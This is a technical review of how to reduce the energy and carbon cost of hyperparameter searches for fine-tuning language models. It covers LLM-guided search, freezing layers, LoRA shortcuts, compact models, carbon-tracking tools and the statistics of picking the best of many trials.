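A language model can replace the statistical model in a Bayesian search. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) built such a tool, LLMTuna, for *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, a study of whether training on synthetic data before ordinary pretraining helps small language models. Before each trial, the program sends Claude Sonnet 4.6 a description of each hyperparameter, a summary of the training code and the results of all earlier trials, and the model returns the values to use. A search stops after 30 trials, or earlier if five in a row fail to improve the best validation score by more than 0.001.

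Stern and colleagues compared LLMTuna with a Bayesian method from the software library Optuna on the same search space. They measured prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better. LLMTuna reached 0.9780 on its tenth trial. Optuna reached 0.9808 on its 22nd and did not improve in the remaining eight. Under the stopping rule, LLMTuna would have finished by the 15th trial, with at most half the training of the Optuna search. This is a single comparison on a pretraining task, and the scores differ by 0.3%.

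The stopping rule does not need a language model. In the example above, a Bayesian search that found its best setting on trial 10 would stop after 15 trials and 135 epochs. The threshold has to be larger than the differences caused by changing the seed, or lucky trials will keep the search going.

The total should include the energy used by the proposing model. In pretraining, this is likely to be a small share. Each trial in the comparison had a budget of 10¹⁸ operations, which would take between 2.5 and 20 kWh on the older chips that Patterson and colleagues measured, and less on current ones. But fine-tuning BERT for entity recognition on CoNLL-2003 takes only 0.021 kWh, so a proposing model that used 0.002 kWh per suggestion would add about a tenth to the energy of each trial.

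Much smaller models can also propose trials. In *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026) used records of 557,100 past searches to train models to imitate existing search methods. The models have 2 million to 80 million parameters, so even the largest is smaller than BERT-base. Klein and colleagues also cite evidence against using general language models for this job, because those models tend to explore too little and have trouble even drawing numbers uniformly at random. A weakness of their own training data for this purpose is that two collections of benchmarks supply 91% of its tasks. Building the dataset also took about 50,600 hours of processor time, which only makes sense if many people use the result.

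### Tuning a partly frozen model

A trial only has to show which settings are best for the final model, so it can train a different one. Jang and colleagues froze some of RoBERTa's 12 layers, so that training left them unchanged, and found that the best learning rate and batch size stayed about the same however many layers they froze. The exception was freezing every pretrained layer and training only the new output layer.

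Freezing saves time because the software can calculate the frozen layers' output once and reuse it. An epoch took 0.53 of the normal time with two layers frozen, 0.44 with four and 0.34 with six. Freezing two of twelve layers should not cut the time nearly in half, so the saving may depend on the code, and it is worth timing an epoch first. At 0.34 of the normal time, the 243 epochs of the full grid would take as long as 83 ordinary epochs. Training the full model once with the best settings would add nine more.

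The settings from the six-layer search gave the full model an average score of 89.0 across the six tasks, against 89.3 with settings from a search on the full model and 88.9 with those from the grid, so most of the gain over the grid disappeared. On the two smallest datasets, with 2,490 and 3,668 training examples, the six-layer search kept nearly all of the gain, but on two much larger ones it did worse than the grid. Most biomedical datasets are closer in size to the small ones, which is encouraging, but two datasets are little evidence.

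### Cheaper trials for LoRA

Jang and colleagues tried a similar shortcut on larger models with LoRA, searching for settings at rank 4 and using them at rank 64. The rank is the width of the matrices that LoRA adds, and a higher rank means more parameters to train. With Llama 2 7B, the shortcut scored slightly worse than a rank-64 search on summarising dialogues (41.3 against 41.7) and slightly better on describing restaurants (70.6 against 69.7). With Llama 3 8B on Korean medical licensing questions, accuracy was 51.2% either way, after averaging several saved versions of the model.

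Lowering the rank saves memory but little energy. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the frozen matrix has 16.8 million parameters. The added matrices together have 524,000 at rank 64 and 33,000 at rank 4. Every token still passes through the frozen matrix, so going from rank 64 to rank 4 removes only about 3% of the layer's arithmetic.

Training on less data reduces computation much further. In *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran each trial on a random 10% of the training examples, after finding that scores on the subset closely tracked scores on the full data. The search could choose from 45,360 combinations of nine ranks, nine scaling factors (which set how strongly the added matrices affect the output), eight batch sizes, ten learning rates and seven dropout rates. In about 30 trials, it found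 settings that performed more than 20% better than standard ones.

Thirty trials on a tenth of the data take about as much training as three full runs, and training the final model adds a fourth. For Qwen3 14B, which used 2.75 kWh per run on medical questions in Sudhi and colleagues' measurements, that is about 11 kWh, compared with 83 kWh for thirty full runs. The saving would be smaller in practice because each trial uses a fixed amount of energy to load and save the model. The method also needs a reasonably large dataset. A tenth of ChemProt's training set is 1,800 examples, but a tenth of PubMedQA's is 45 questions, which gives only three updates per epoch at a batch size of 16.

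Baek and colleagues also used a language model to guide the search, but differently from LLMTuna. They wrote each combination of hyperparameters as text, explaining what each one does, and a frozen language model turned the text into numbers for a Gaussian process. As they describe the algorithm, it does this for every untried combination before each trial. That is about 1.4 million short texts over 30 trials, and the energy used to process them should count towards the total for the search.

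Tuning the learning rate deserves more trials than choosing a LoRA variant. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine proposed improvements on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. With the learning rate tuned for each method, the best scores were within 1 to 2% of each other. On Qwen3 0.6B, the best and worst of the ten methods differed by 0.84%. The best learning rates differed much more. PiSSA, which starts the added matrices from the main components of the pretrained ones, needed a rate about ten times lower than ordinary LoRA.

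A comparison at a single learning rate can favour whichever method suits that rate. Lee and colleagues found that 46 of 64 earlier papers on LoRA used a fixed learning rate. For someone with a small budget, this is a reason to leave LoRA variants out of the search. Trying ten methods at seven learning rates takes 70 trials, compared with seven for ordinary LoRA alone.

### Compact models

Choosing a smaller pretrained model makes every trial cheaper, including the final run. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bioformer*, pretrained two small biomedical versions of BERT from scratch. Each has about 43 million parameters, 60% fewer than BERT-base. Bioformer-8L has eight layers, and Bioformer-16L has 16 narrower ones. Fang and colleagues tested them on 15 biomedical datasets against PubMedBERT and BioBERT:

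| Model | Average score | Fine-tuning speed relative to BioBERT |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT (abstracts only) | 82.77 | about 1 |
| Bioformer-16L | 82.71 | 2 |
| Bioformer-8L | 82.07 | 2.8 |
| BioBERT | 82.02 | 1 |

Bioformer-16L's average score dropped very little, and it had the best question-answering score of the models. Each score is the average of five runs with different seeds.

The speed matters because these scores took a lot of tuning. For every model and dataset, Fang and colleagues tried three batch sizes and three learning rates, trained for up to 20 epochs and kept the version with the best validation score. That is up to 180 epochs for each model and dataset, before repeats. On Bioformer-8L, 180 epochs take as long as 64 on BioBERT. Across the five models and 15 datasets, the grids alone needed 675 trials.

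The speedup was measured on a P100 GPU with texts of 512 tokens, and energy was not measured. Energy should fall by a similar factor if the GPU draws the same power for both models, but equal power draw is less certain on short sentences.

However, settings tuned on Bioformer should not be assumed to suit PubMedBERT. Jang and colleagues' result concerns frozen and unfrozen versions of the same pretrained model, and Tinn and colleagues found that models with different pretraining could need very different numbers of epochs on the same small dataset.

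### When distillation pays for itself

Another way to get a compact model is distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Wang and colleagues distilled their own DistilBERT and measured the energy used at 187.74 kWh, about half that of pretraining BERT.

In the text of their paper, they estimate that 86 fine-tuning runs on a task like MNLI would repay this cost. Their own measurements give a different answer. An MNLI run used 0.938 kWh with BERT and 0.481 kWh with DistilBERT:

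- saving per run: 0.938 − 0.481 = 0.457 kWh
- runs needed: 187.74 ÷ 0.457 ≈ 411

The same calculation for RTE, using the rounded figures of 0.008 and 0.004 kWh, gives 47,000 runs, which matches the paper's text. So the 86 is probably a mistake.

At 27 trials per search, the 411 runs needed to recover the energy used in distillation amount to about 15 searches on a dataset as large as MNLI. On the much smaller CoNLL-2003, a run uses 0.0206 kWh with BERT and 0.0110 kWh with DistilBERT, so breaking even takes about 19,600 runs, or more than 700 searches. A laboratory that distils its own biomedical model only for fine-tuning is unlikely to recover the energy on datasets of that size, though the main reason to distil is often to reduce the compute needed to run the finished model. Downloading an existing compact model adds nothing to the energy used to make it, so it saves energy from the first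 trial.

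## Measuring the energy and carbon of the runs

While a search runs, software can read how much electricity the computer uses. One formula turns the readings into emissions:

emissions = sum of (power × time interval) × PUE × carbon intensity

Power multiplied by time gives energy, multiplying by the PUE adds the data centre's cooling and other overhead, and the carbon intensity converts kWh into grams of CO2e. For example, Wang and colleagues measured a BERT fine-tuning run on CoNLL-2003 that took 149 seconds at about 500 watts, which is 0.021 kWh. In a data centre with the average PUE of 1.59 that Patterson and colleagues used, the run would need 0.033 kWh. On a grid at 475 g per kWh, it would emit about 16 g of CO2e.

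### How CodeCarbon measures a run

Many researchers use CodeCarbon, a free Python library, for this calculation. The user puts the training call inside a "tracker" block, and the library writes the running time, energy and emissions to a file. CodeCarbon's *Track Carbon Emissions with HuggingFace Transformers* has a complete example for DistilBERT. By default the library takes a reading every 15 seconds. According to CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, it covers the GPU, CPU and memory but leaves out disks, network, cooling and power supply losses.

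The GPU reading is the most reliable of the three. Nvidia cards from the Volta generation onwards keep a running total of the energy they have used. CodeCarbon subtracts the previous total from the current one, so it includes any spikes between readings. Older cards, such as the GTX 1080 Ti in the DUVEL server, have no such counter. For these, and for many virtual or partitioned GPUs, CodeCarbon samples the power once a second and misses any changes between samples. If it finds no supported GPU software, it records the GPU's energy as zero, which would leave out most of the energy used in fine-tuning. The reading also covers the whole card, including any other user's job on it.

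For the CPU, the library uses the processor's own energy counters if it can. On Linux, only an administrator can read them by default, and most containers and virtual machines do not have them at all. Without them, CodeCarbon estimates the power from how busy the processor is:

CPU power = TDP × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)

TDP is the thermal design power, the manufacturer's figure for the heat that the cooling has to remove. A 65-watt processor at half load is estimated to draw about 14 watts. CodeCarbon's developers did not base the shape of the curve relating load to power on measurements. In their own tests, the estimate was between 60% too low and 190% too high, according to CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If a CPU draws 100 watts, the estimate could be anything from 40 to 290 watts, a large error on a machine that draws 500 watts in total.

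Memory power is nearly always an estimate. CodeCarbon infers the number of memory modules from the total capacity and assigns about 5 watts to each, with less for those after the fourth. It assigns 20 watts to both a 32 GB and a 64 GB desktop, and 38 watts to both a 128 GB and a 1 TB server.

The library assumes a PUE of 1.0 unless the user changes it, so by default it adds no energy for cooling. For carbon intensity, it uses the first available of these, in order: a value set by the user, the cloud provider's region, a live reading from Electricity Maps, a regional or national average, and the world average of 475 g per kWh. The results file does not record which source was used. If the library failed to locate a computer in France, where the grid emits about 35 g per kWh, it would use the world average and overstate emissions nearly 14-fold.

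### Six tools on the same runs

Bannour, Ghannay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the carbon footprint of NLP methods*, compared six carbon-measurement tools on entity recognition in French. They trained two models on broadcast news (1.35 million tokens) and on the two parts of the medical corpus QUAERO French Med, EMEA (40,000 tokens) and MEDLINE (32,000 tokens). One model builds on CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, and the other is an older, smaller network. They did every run twice, once on a laboratory server with GTX 1080 Ti cards and once on a shared computing facility with V100 cards.

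Two of the tools, Green Algorithms and ML CO2 Impact, are web calculators that work from the hardware and running time the user types in. Carbon Tracker, Experiment Impact Tracker and Energy Usage read the hardware during the run. Cumulator multiplies the running time and GPU load by a fixed power for a typical GPU. For the CamemBERT model on the laboratory server, they gave these results:

| Tool | News, kWh | News, g CO2e | News, g per kWh | MEDLINE, kWh | MEDLINE, g CO2e |
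|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment Impact Tracker | 1.399 | 78 | 56 | 0.045 | 30 |
| Green Algorithms | 1.38 | 350 | 254 | 0.08 | 21 |
| Carbon Tracker | 0.809 | 238 | 294 | 0.046 | 13 |
| ML CO2 Impact | 0.68 | 290 | 426 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Cumulator | not given | 302 | not given | not given | 26 |
| Energy Usage | 0.001 | 0.5 | 424 | 0.000003 | 0.001 |

The fourth column shows emissions divided by energy. The tool Energy Usage apparently left out the GPU because of a bug, which Bannour and colleagues reported to its developers. Among the other tools, the energy figures for the news run vary twofold and the emissions figures 4.5-fold, with Experiment Impact Tracker giving the highest energy and the lowest emissions.

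The tools' carbon estimates differ mostly because they use different carbon intensities. The French grid emitted 30 to 40 g per kWh, but Carbon Tracker used the 2017 European average of 294 g, and ML CO2 Impact used its default of 432 g. Bannour and colleagues give 39 g as the value in Green Algorithms, but the tool's emissions and energy figures imply 254 g. At 35 g per kWh for every tool, the estimates for the news run would range from 24 to 49 g. The French values that Bannour and colleagues checked also varied, from 31 to 53 g per kWh, depending on the source and year.

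The energy figures differ for other reasons. The news run took 2 hours 44 minutes, and ML CO2 Impact multiplies that by the card's rated 250 watts, which gives 0.68 kWh. Green Algorithms also starts from rated power but applies a PUE of 1.67, which accounts for about two thirds of the difference between the two figures. Carbon Tracker and Experiment Impact Tracker agree closely on MEDLINE but differ by a factor of 1.7 on the news corpus, and the paper does not explain why. Experiment Impact Tracker's emission figure of 30 g for MEDLINE also looks wrong, because 0.045 kWh at its stated 47.6 g per kWh should give about 2 g.

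Two of the six tools reported zero emissions for training the older network on MEDLINE because the run took only about three minutes. Many fine-tuning trials are just as short, so adding up such a tool's per-trial figures could miss most of a search's emissions.

The CamemBERT run on news text used about a third less energy on the shared facility than on the server, as measured by both Carbon Tracker and Experiment Impact Tracker. Bannour and colleagues think the newer GPUs are the likely reason. They also note that a dictionary method, which needs very little computing, still had the best published result on the medical corpus.

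### Checks against a wall meter

A meter at the socket measures all the power a machine draws, including the fans and the losses in the power supply. Wang and colleagues plugged their servers into household meters, read the display each time CodeCarbon recorded a value, and divided the meter's total by CodeCarbon's. The ratio was about 1.05 on the RTX 8000 machine and 1.09 on the A100 machine. They used a coefficient of 1.059 for all their results. Single runs on the A100 machine ranged from 1.057 to 1.170, so a coefficient from one run could be off by several percent.

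Later tests showed larger gaps. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) used a camera to record readings from a cheap energy meter and compared them with CodeCarbon 3.0.1 on a workstation with an RTX 4090. Across 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, CodeCarbon was consistently 20 to 30% too low, so its figures need multiplying by about 1.25 to 1.43. Estimates based on rated power, the method ML CO2 Impact uses, ranged from 40% too low to 40% too high. They were too high for small models and too low for large ones because they assumed a constant 300 watts for the GPU, while the whole machine drew up to 534. When the models ran on the CPU alone, the absolute errors were more than ten times larger in nearly every case. Fischer tested only one machine, and only during inference, not training.

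Part of the difference between 1.059 and Fischer's figures may come from a change in CodeCarbon. Before version 3, the library estimated memory power at 3 watts per 8 GB. For the 251 GB in Wang and colleagues' RTX 8000 machine, that would come to 94 watts, almost a fifth of what the machine drew. The current rule gives 38 watts for a server with eight modules. Older readings may therefore have been closer to the meter partly because the memory estimate was generous, and a coefficient from one version may not suit the next.

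Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, used a calibrated laboratory meter to measure training runs on a server with four H100 GPUs. When idle, the server drew 783 watts more than the sum of its CPU, memory and GPU readings. Under heavy CPU load, the gap rose to 941 watts. Popular tools cover this gap with general assumptions, such as an average PUE. Measuring it on the server itself cut the largest error from 10.3% to 8.9%, or to 6.6% if the researchers also knew roughly how heavy the load would be.

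The accuracy of software energy readings also depends on how the software queries the GPU. Kocher and colleagues trained 500 image models on one GPU and queried nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line tool, ten times a second. In 39% of the epochs they got ten readings or fewer, although an epoch lasted 11.8 seconds on average and should have produced more than a hundred. The energy readings for single epochs had a correlation of only 0.64 with the meter, compared with 0.99 for whole training runs. Querying the library underneath nvidia-smi, which CodeCarbon also uses, raised the per-epoch correlation to 0.99. The choice of query method matters for SM2 because it relies on energy readings from short trials. The total can still be wrong when the correlation is high, since readings that are always 25% too low would correlate perfectly with the meter.

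Even when the query is correct, the accuracy of the reading depends on the sensor. On recent Nvidia GPUs, nvidia-smi's data cover only about 25% of the running time, according to earlier research that *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reviews. The errors are smaller for steady loads. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) cites error margins of about 5% for Nvidia's GPU sensors and 2 watts for Intel's CPU counters. Fine-tuning is a fairly steady load, so the parts of the machine without sensors are probably a larger source of error.

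*The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026) suggests correcting for losses inside local machines with a PUE-like factor, which is in effect what Wang and colleagues' coefficient does. A server in a data centre needs both the coefficient, for losses inside the machine, and the PUE, for the building. A coefficient of 1.059 and a PUE of 1.59 would together raise the software's reading by 68%.

### Idle power, failed runs and the hardware itself

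A server's idle power can exceed the power a GPU uses for training. In Kocher and colleagues' tests, a single GPU in use drew between 146 and 305 watts, far less than the server's unmeasured 783 watts. A trial running alone would account for all 783 watts, while four trials on four GPUs would account for about 200 watts each. If the server then sat idle for eight hours between two batches of trials, it would use another 6.3 kWh, about half of the 13 kWh estimated earlier for the whole five-model comparison. Whether to count those hours depends on whether anyone would otherwise have switched the server off or used it for something else.

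Trackers also miss runs made without them, such as early tests, crashed trials and abandoned searches. Lannelongue, Grealey and Inouye (2021) account for these runs in their *Green Algorithms* calculator with a "pragmatic scaling factor", which multiplies one run's footprint by the number of repeats. They estimated that pretraining BERT once emits 754 kg of CO2e, at the world average carbon intensity and a PUE of 1.67. For a hyperparameter search they used a factor of 100, which gives 75 tonnes and assumes 100 full-length pretraining runs. For a fine-tuning search, the factor has the same weakness as the K-runs rule, so a log of the actual trials is more accurate.

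Embodied emissions come from making the hardware. None of the six tools that Bannour and colleagues compared included them in full. They cite a study of CPU servers in a Grenoble data centre, where manufacturing accounted for around 40% of the emissions from an hour of CPU use. Including manufacturing would raise an electricity-only figure by about two thirds. The share is that high partly because French electricity emits so little carbon, and it would be lower on a coal-heavy grid. In 2021, Bannour and colleagues found no published estimate of the embodied emissions of GPUs.

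### A calculator that includes the hardware

Mozafari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research*, have since built a calculator that includes a share of the emissions from making the GPU (embodied emissions). It runs in a web browser, so it suits researchers who cannot install software on a shared cluster. The user enters the GPU type, running time and location, and the calculator applies a PUE. It can also fetch the grid's hourly carbon intensity.

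Their small-laboratory example is a group in Montreal that fine-tunes a language model with 7 billion parameters on one A100 for 12 hours:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 5.0 kWh | 3.0 kWh |
| Emissions from electricity, at 10 g per kWh | 0.05 kg | 0.03 kg |
| Embodied emissions | 0.02 kg | 0.02 kg |
| Total | 0.07 kg | 0.05 kg |

Using 16-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic and loading the data in parallel cut the running time by 35% and the average power by 10%. Both changes apply to every trial in a search. In Montreal they save 20 g of CO2e per run, and on a grid that emits 475 g per kWh they would save 950 g. The example is calculated from assumed values, not measured on a real run.

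Mozafari and colleagues conclude from one example that the hardware's footprint "remains dominant" on a clean grid, but by their own numbers it is 29% of the total before the changes and 40% after. In another example, a university cluster uses 1,900 kWh in a month, and their comparison of tools lists the 665 kg total as including embodied emissions. But 1,900 kWh × 0.25 kg/kWh × a PUE of 1.4 is already 665 kg, so the total includes nothing for the hardware.

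In their sensitivity analysis, they varied the grid's carbon intensity by 30% either way, the PUE from 1.1 to 1.7 and hardware utilization from 50% to 95%. Carbon intensity and PUE had the most influence on the result. The formula multiplies its terms, so raising the PUE from 1.1 to 1.7 raises the emissions from electricity by 55%. Varying carbon intensity by 30% is reasonable if the location is known and only the hour or year is in doubt, but the differences between locations are far larger. In the cluster example, running jobs at hours when the grid was cleaner lowered the average carbon intensity from 0.25 to 0.17 kg per kWh and the month's emissions by 32%, with no change in energy use.

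### The same search on different grids

Emissions from the 13 kWh search estimated earlier can vary widely depending on where it runs. Wang and colleagues used two machines in Pennsylvania, one in Pittsburgh, where electricity emitted 1,046 pounds of CO2 per MWh (475 g per kWh), and one in Haverford, where it emitted 673 pounds (305 g). Among the US states in CodeCarbon's data, Vermont has the lowest value and West Virginia the highest.

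| Location | g per kWh | Emissions of 13 kWh | With a PUE of 1.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 24 | 0.3 kg | 0.5 kg |
| France | 35 | 0.5 kg | 0.7 kg |
| Haverford | 305 | 4.0 kg | 6.3 kg |
| Pittsburgh | 475 | 6.2 kg | 9.8 kg |
| West Virginia | 893 | 11.6 kg | 18.5 kg |

Every row is for the same computation, but running it in Pittsburgh produces nearly 14 times the emissions of running it in France. The 13 kWh figure already includes Wang and colleagues' wall-meter correction.

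Embodied emissions would add little to most of these figures. The rates in Mozafari and colleagues' examples work out at 1.7 to 3.4 g per hour for an A100. Using 13 kWh at 500 watts takes 26 hours, so the GPU's embodied emissions would be 44 to 88 g. That is about 1% of the Pittsburgh total but 10 to 19% of the French one, not counting the rest of the server.

### Logging a whole search

Tracking only the best run would miss almost everything. In the 13 kWh search, which has 450 trials, the longest possible winning run uses 0.049 kWh, or 0.4% of the total. The following procedure records the rest:

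1. Before the first trial, make the CPU's energy counters readable. CodeCarbon's *Improve Measurement Accuracy with RAPL* explains how, and it requires administrator access. Check the start-up messages to see whether the library is reading the counters or estimating from load.
2. Set the carbon intensity by hand, and note its source and year.
3. Run one typical trial with a meter at the socket and divide the meter's kWh by the software's. On a shared cluster, ask the operator for the server's measured energy and the building's PUE. CodeCarbon can apply the combined factor through its PUE setting, and its energy figures then already include it, so do not multiply by it again.
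4. Start one tracker on each machine before the first trial and stop it after the last. This captures scoring, data loading, crashed trials and idle gaps, and avoids losing short runs to rounding. Separate trackers around trials that run side by side on one machine can count the same energy several times.
5. For every trial, save the hyperparameters, the seed, the start and end times, the number of epochs completed, the validation score and whether it finished, stopped early or crashed. Write the first part of the record when the trial starts, so that a run that dies still leaves a trace.
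6. Keep the records of test runs and abandoned searches with the others. If a run has no energy reading, multiply its running time by the average power of similar runs.
7. Add up the energy of everything, and list the winning run separately.

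## Checking that the gain is real

The highest validation score in a search is usually higher than the score the same model would get on new data. A trial can come first because its settings are good or because it was lucky, and the more trials a search runs, the more likely it is that one scores high by luck.

Suppose someone runs 30 trials with identical hyperparameters and changes only the seed. If single runs average an F1 of 80 with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the 30 will score about 82 on average. Compared with a typical single run, that would look like a gain of 2 points from the search, but it would come only from variation between seeds.

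### The expected best of n trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, gave a formula for the best validation score to expect after n trials. It needs no extra training, only the scores of the B trials that a search has already run. Sort these scores from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_B. A trial drawn at random from them has a chance of i/B of scoring no higher than vᵢ, so n independent draws all score no higher than vᵢ with probability (i/B)ⁿ. Subtracting the same probability for the next score down gives the chance that the best of the n is exactly vᵢ. The expected best is the average of the scores, weighted by these chances:

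E(best of n) = Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ], summed from i = 1 to B

If five trials have F1 scores of 78, 80, 81, 82 and 84, the formula gives their mean, 81.0, for n = 1. For n = 2 the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best is 82.1. For n = 5 it is 83.3. The formula requires independent draws, which random search and reruns with new seeds provide but Bayesian search does not.

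The value for n = 5 is below the 84 that the search reached because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula therefore underestimates the expected best on average. Their version draws without repetition and gives 82.4 for n = 2 and 84 for n = 5. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared the two versions and a third. Tang and colleagues' version varied more from one search to the next and picked the worse of two text classifiers more often when each had 15 to 30 trials. The original had the smallest average squared error, and Dodge and colleagues still recommend it. A margin of error is hard to give with either version. When Tang and colleagues built 95% confidence intervals by resampling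 the trials, the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at n = 20.

The formula also shows that the better of two models can depend on the search budget. In *Show Your Work*, a simple logistic regression and a small neural network each had 50 random trials on a sentiment task. The logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher one for larger budgets. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, the expected best score matched the published score only after 55 trials, or 18 GPU-days. The paper that introduced BiDAF did not describe any search.

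If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is the mean plus a number of standard deviations that depends only on the number of trials. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) gives this number as 1.16 for five trials and 1.54 for ten. The same calculation gives 2.04 for 30 trials and 2.51 for 100. Going from five trials to 30 uses six times the energy and raises the expected best score by 0.9 standard deviations, while going from 30 to 100 raises it by only about half a standard deviation.

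### What carries over to the test set

Some of the winning model's advantage comes from its settings, and this part carries over to the test set and to anyone who trains with the same settings. Some comes from a lucky random seed, which can also make the saved model better on the test set, but that benefit is lost when the model is retrained with another seed. The rest arises because the model happens to suit the particular examples in the validation set, and it disappears on new examples.

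The choice of validation examples can change a model's measured accuracy considerably. For a model that answers 70% of questions correctly, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points on 50 questions, the size of PubMedQA's validation set, and 1.4 points on 1,000. Trials in one search answer the same questions, so comparing them cancels part of this error.

Bajgar and colleagues put the part that carries over into one formula:

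expected test score of the winner = mean test score + ρ × σ × c

Here σ is the standard deviation of the test scores, c is the multiplier for the number of trials (1.16 for five trials), and ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores across trials. They measured ρ by training two networks many times, one for image recognition and one for reading comprehension. When only the seed changed, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.18. When the reading model's hyperparameters changed too, its correlation rose to 0.83.

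| Trials | Winner's lead on the validation set | Part kept on the test set, seeds only (ρ = 0.18) | Part kept on the test set, hyperparameters vary (ρ = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.28 | 1.28 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.37 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.45 | 2.08 |

All leads are measured in standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best of 30 seeds loses more than four fifths of its apparent gain on the test set, while a search over settings that really differ keeps most of its gain. The correlation will be lower than 0.83 if the validation set is small or if the search range is so narrow that all the settings are about equally good.

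Real scores are often not normally distributed. In the search on the reading model, the winner's expected test accuracy was 61.3% with one trial, 63.3% with five and 63.5% with 20. Normally distributed scores would have given another clear rise between five and 20 trials, but these scores had a long tail of poor results and little room for improvement at the top.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar test on larger models, in which a LoRA fine-tuning run was repeated with only the seed changed. The variance between runs was about twice the variance from the limited number of test questions. The usual error bar on a benchmark score covers only the test questions, so it leaves out the larger source of noise.

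### Many seeds with fixed settings

Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested how much choosing among random seeds can raise BERT-large's score. On each of three small datasets, they combined 25 seeds for the output layer's starting values with 25 seeds for the order of the data, for 625 runs per dataset. On the larger SST dataset, they used 15 seeds of each kind, for 225 runs. Every run had three epochs, a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The two kinds of seed contributed about equally to the spread in scores.

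| Dataset | Standard deviation (points) | Best run | Earlier published results for BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 6.1 | 91.4 | 88.0 and 90.7 |
| RTE (inference) | 6.9 | 77.3 | 70.0 and 70.4 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 10.1 | 67.6 | 60.6 and 62.1 |
| SST (sentiment) | 0.28 | 95.1 | 92.5 and 93.2 |

The best BERT run on MRPC scored higher than the published results for three newer models, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT. These are all validation scores, and the best runs were chosen on the same examples. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so a score of 77.3 has a standard error of 2.5 points, which does not account for picking the best of 625 runs. The table does not show how much of the seven-point gain on RTE would remain on a test set.

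Some seeds did well on several tasks. One starting point for the output layer was the best of 25 on both CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third of 15 on SST. This suggests that part of the seed's effect is a real property of the model, although a good seed only helps someone who uses the same code and the same kind of output layer.

Many of the poor runs were visibly failing early in training. On CoLA, halfway through the first epoch was enough to identify them. Dodge and colleagues therefore tested a form of successive halving with a single cut. For a budget equal to 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan was to start 41 runs, stop 30 of them after 30% of the training and finish the other 11:

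41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20 full runs

Finishing all 41 runs would have taken twice as much computation. The early-stopping plan did slightly better than 20 runs trained to the end, for the same computation, and the other datasets showed similar gains. The comparison somewhat favors early stopping, because the researchers used the same runs to choose the best plan for each budget and to measure the improvement.

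The early cut probably works so well here because it removes runs that have failed outright. On SST, where runs rarely fail, the ranking became reliable only after two of the three epochs.

Dodge and colleagues also recommend checking the validation score ten times per epoch and keeping the best version of the model, which raised the expected best score. But each check is another chance to get a high score by luck, and a three-epoch run counted as one trial has 30 of them.

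### Recommended settings against an automatic search

*An Empirical Study on Hyperparameter Optimization for Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models* (Liu and Wang, 2021) tests whether an automatic search beats the settings that a model's developers recommend. Liu and Wang used the base-size versions of ELECTRA and RoBERTa on GLUE, a set of nine general-language tasks. They dropped the tasks on which grid search took more than two hours, which left eight for ELECTRA and five for RoBERTa, a total of 13 cases.

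The grids came from the papers that introduced the two models. ELECTRA's grid had three learning rates, which took three trials, and RoBERTa's combined three learning rates with two batch sizes, which took six. The automatic searches covered ranges around the same values and also varied warmup, weight decay and two kinds of dropout. Liu and Wang compared random search, random search with ASHA, and Bayesian optimisation with ASHA. They first gave each method as much time as the grid search, and they ran each search three times.

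Given the same time as grid search, the automatic searches often did worse. On RTE, ELECTRA's grid search scored 76.8 on the test set, while the three automatic methods averaged between 74.1 and 75.6. Random search had time for only about four to nine trials per task, which is few for six hyperparameters. The automatic methods did most clearly better with ELECTRA on CoLA, where they averaged 61.2 to 64.1, compared with 58.5 for grid search.

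Some searches overfit the validation set, beating the grid there but losing to it on the test set. Liu and Wang list 9 such runs out of 72 for ELECTRA and 13 out of 45 for RoBERTa, although the caption of the RoBERTa table gives 11.

They then tried to repair the failures. If a search overfitted, they narrowed its range by fixing some hyperparameters at the recommended values. If it simply lagged behind the grid, they gave it four times the grid's time. Random search with ELECTRA on RTE went through three rounds of this:

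| Search | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search with recommended settings | 84.1 | 76.8 |
| Random search, same time as the grid | 82.2 | 75.6 |
| Round 1: four times the time | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| Round 2: warmup fixed | 83.1 | 74.4 |
| Round 3: only the learning rate varies | 84.2 | 75.4 |

Over the three rounds, average validation accuracy rose by 2.0 points, but test accuracy fell by 0.2. Random search ended slightly ahead of grid search on the validation set but 1.4 points behind it on the test set.

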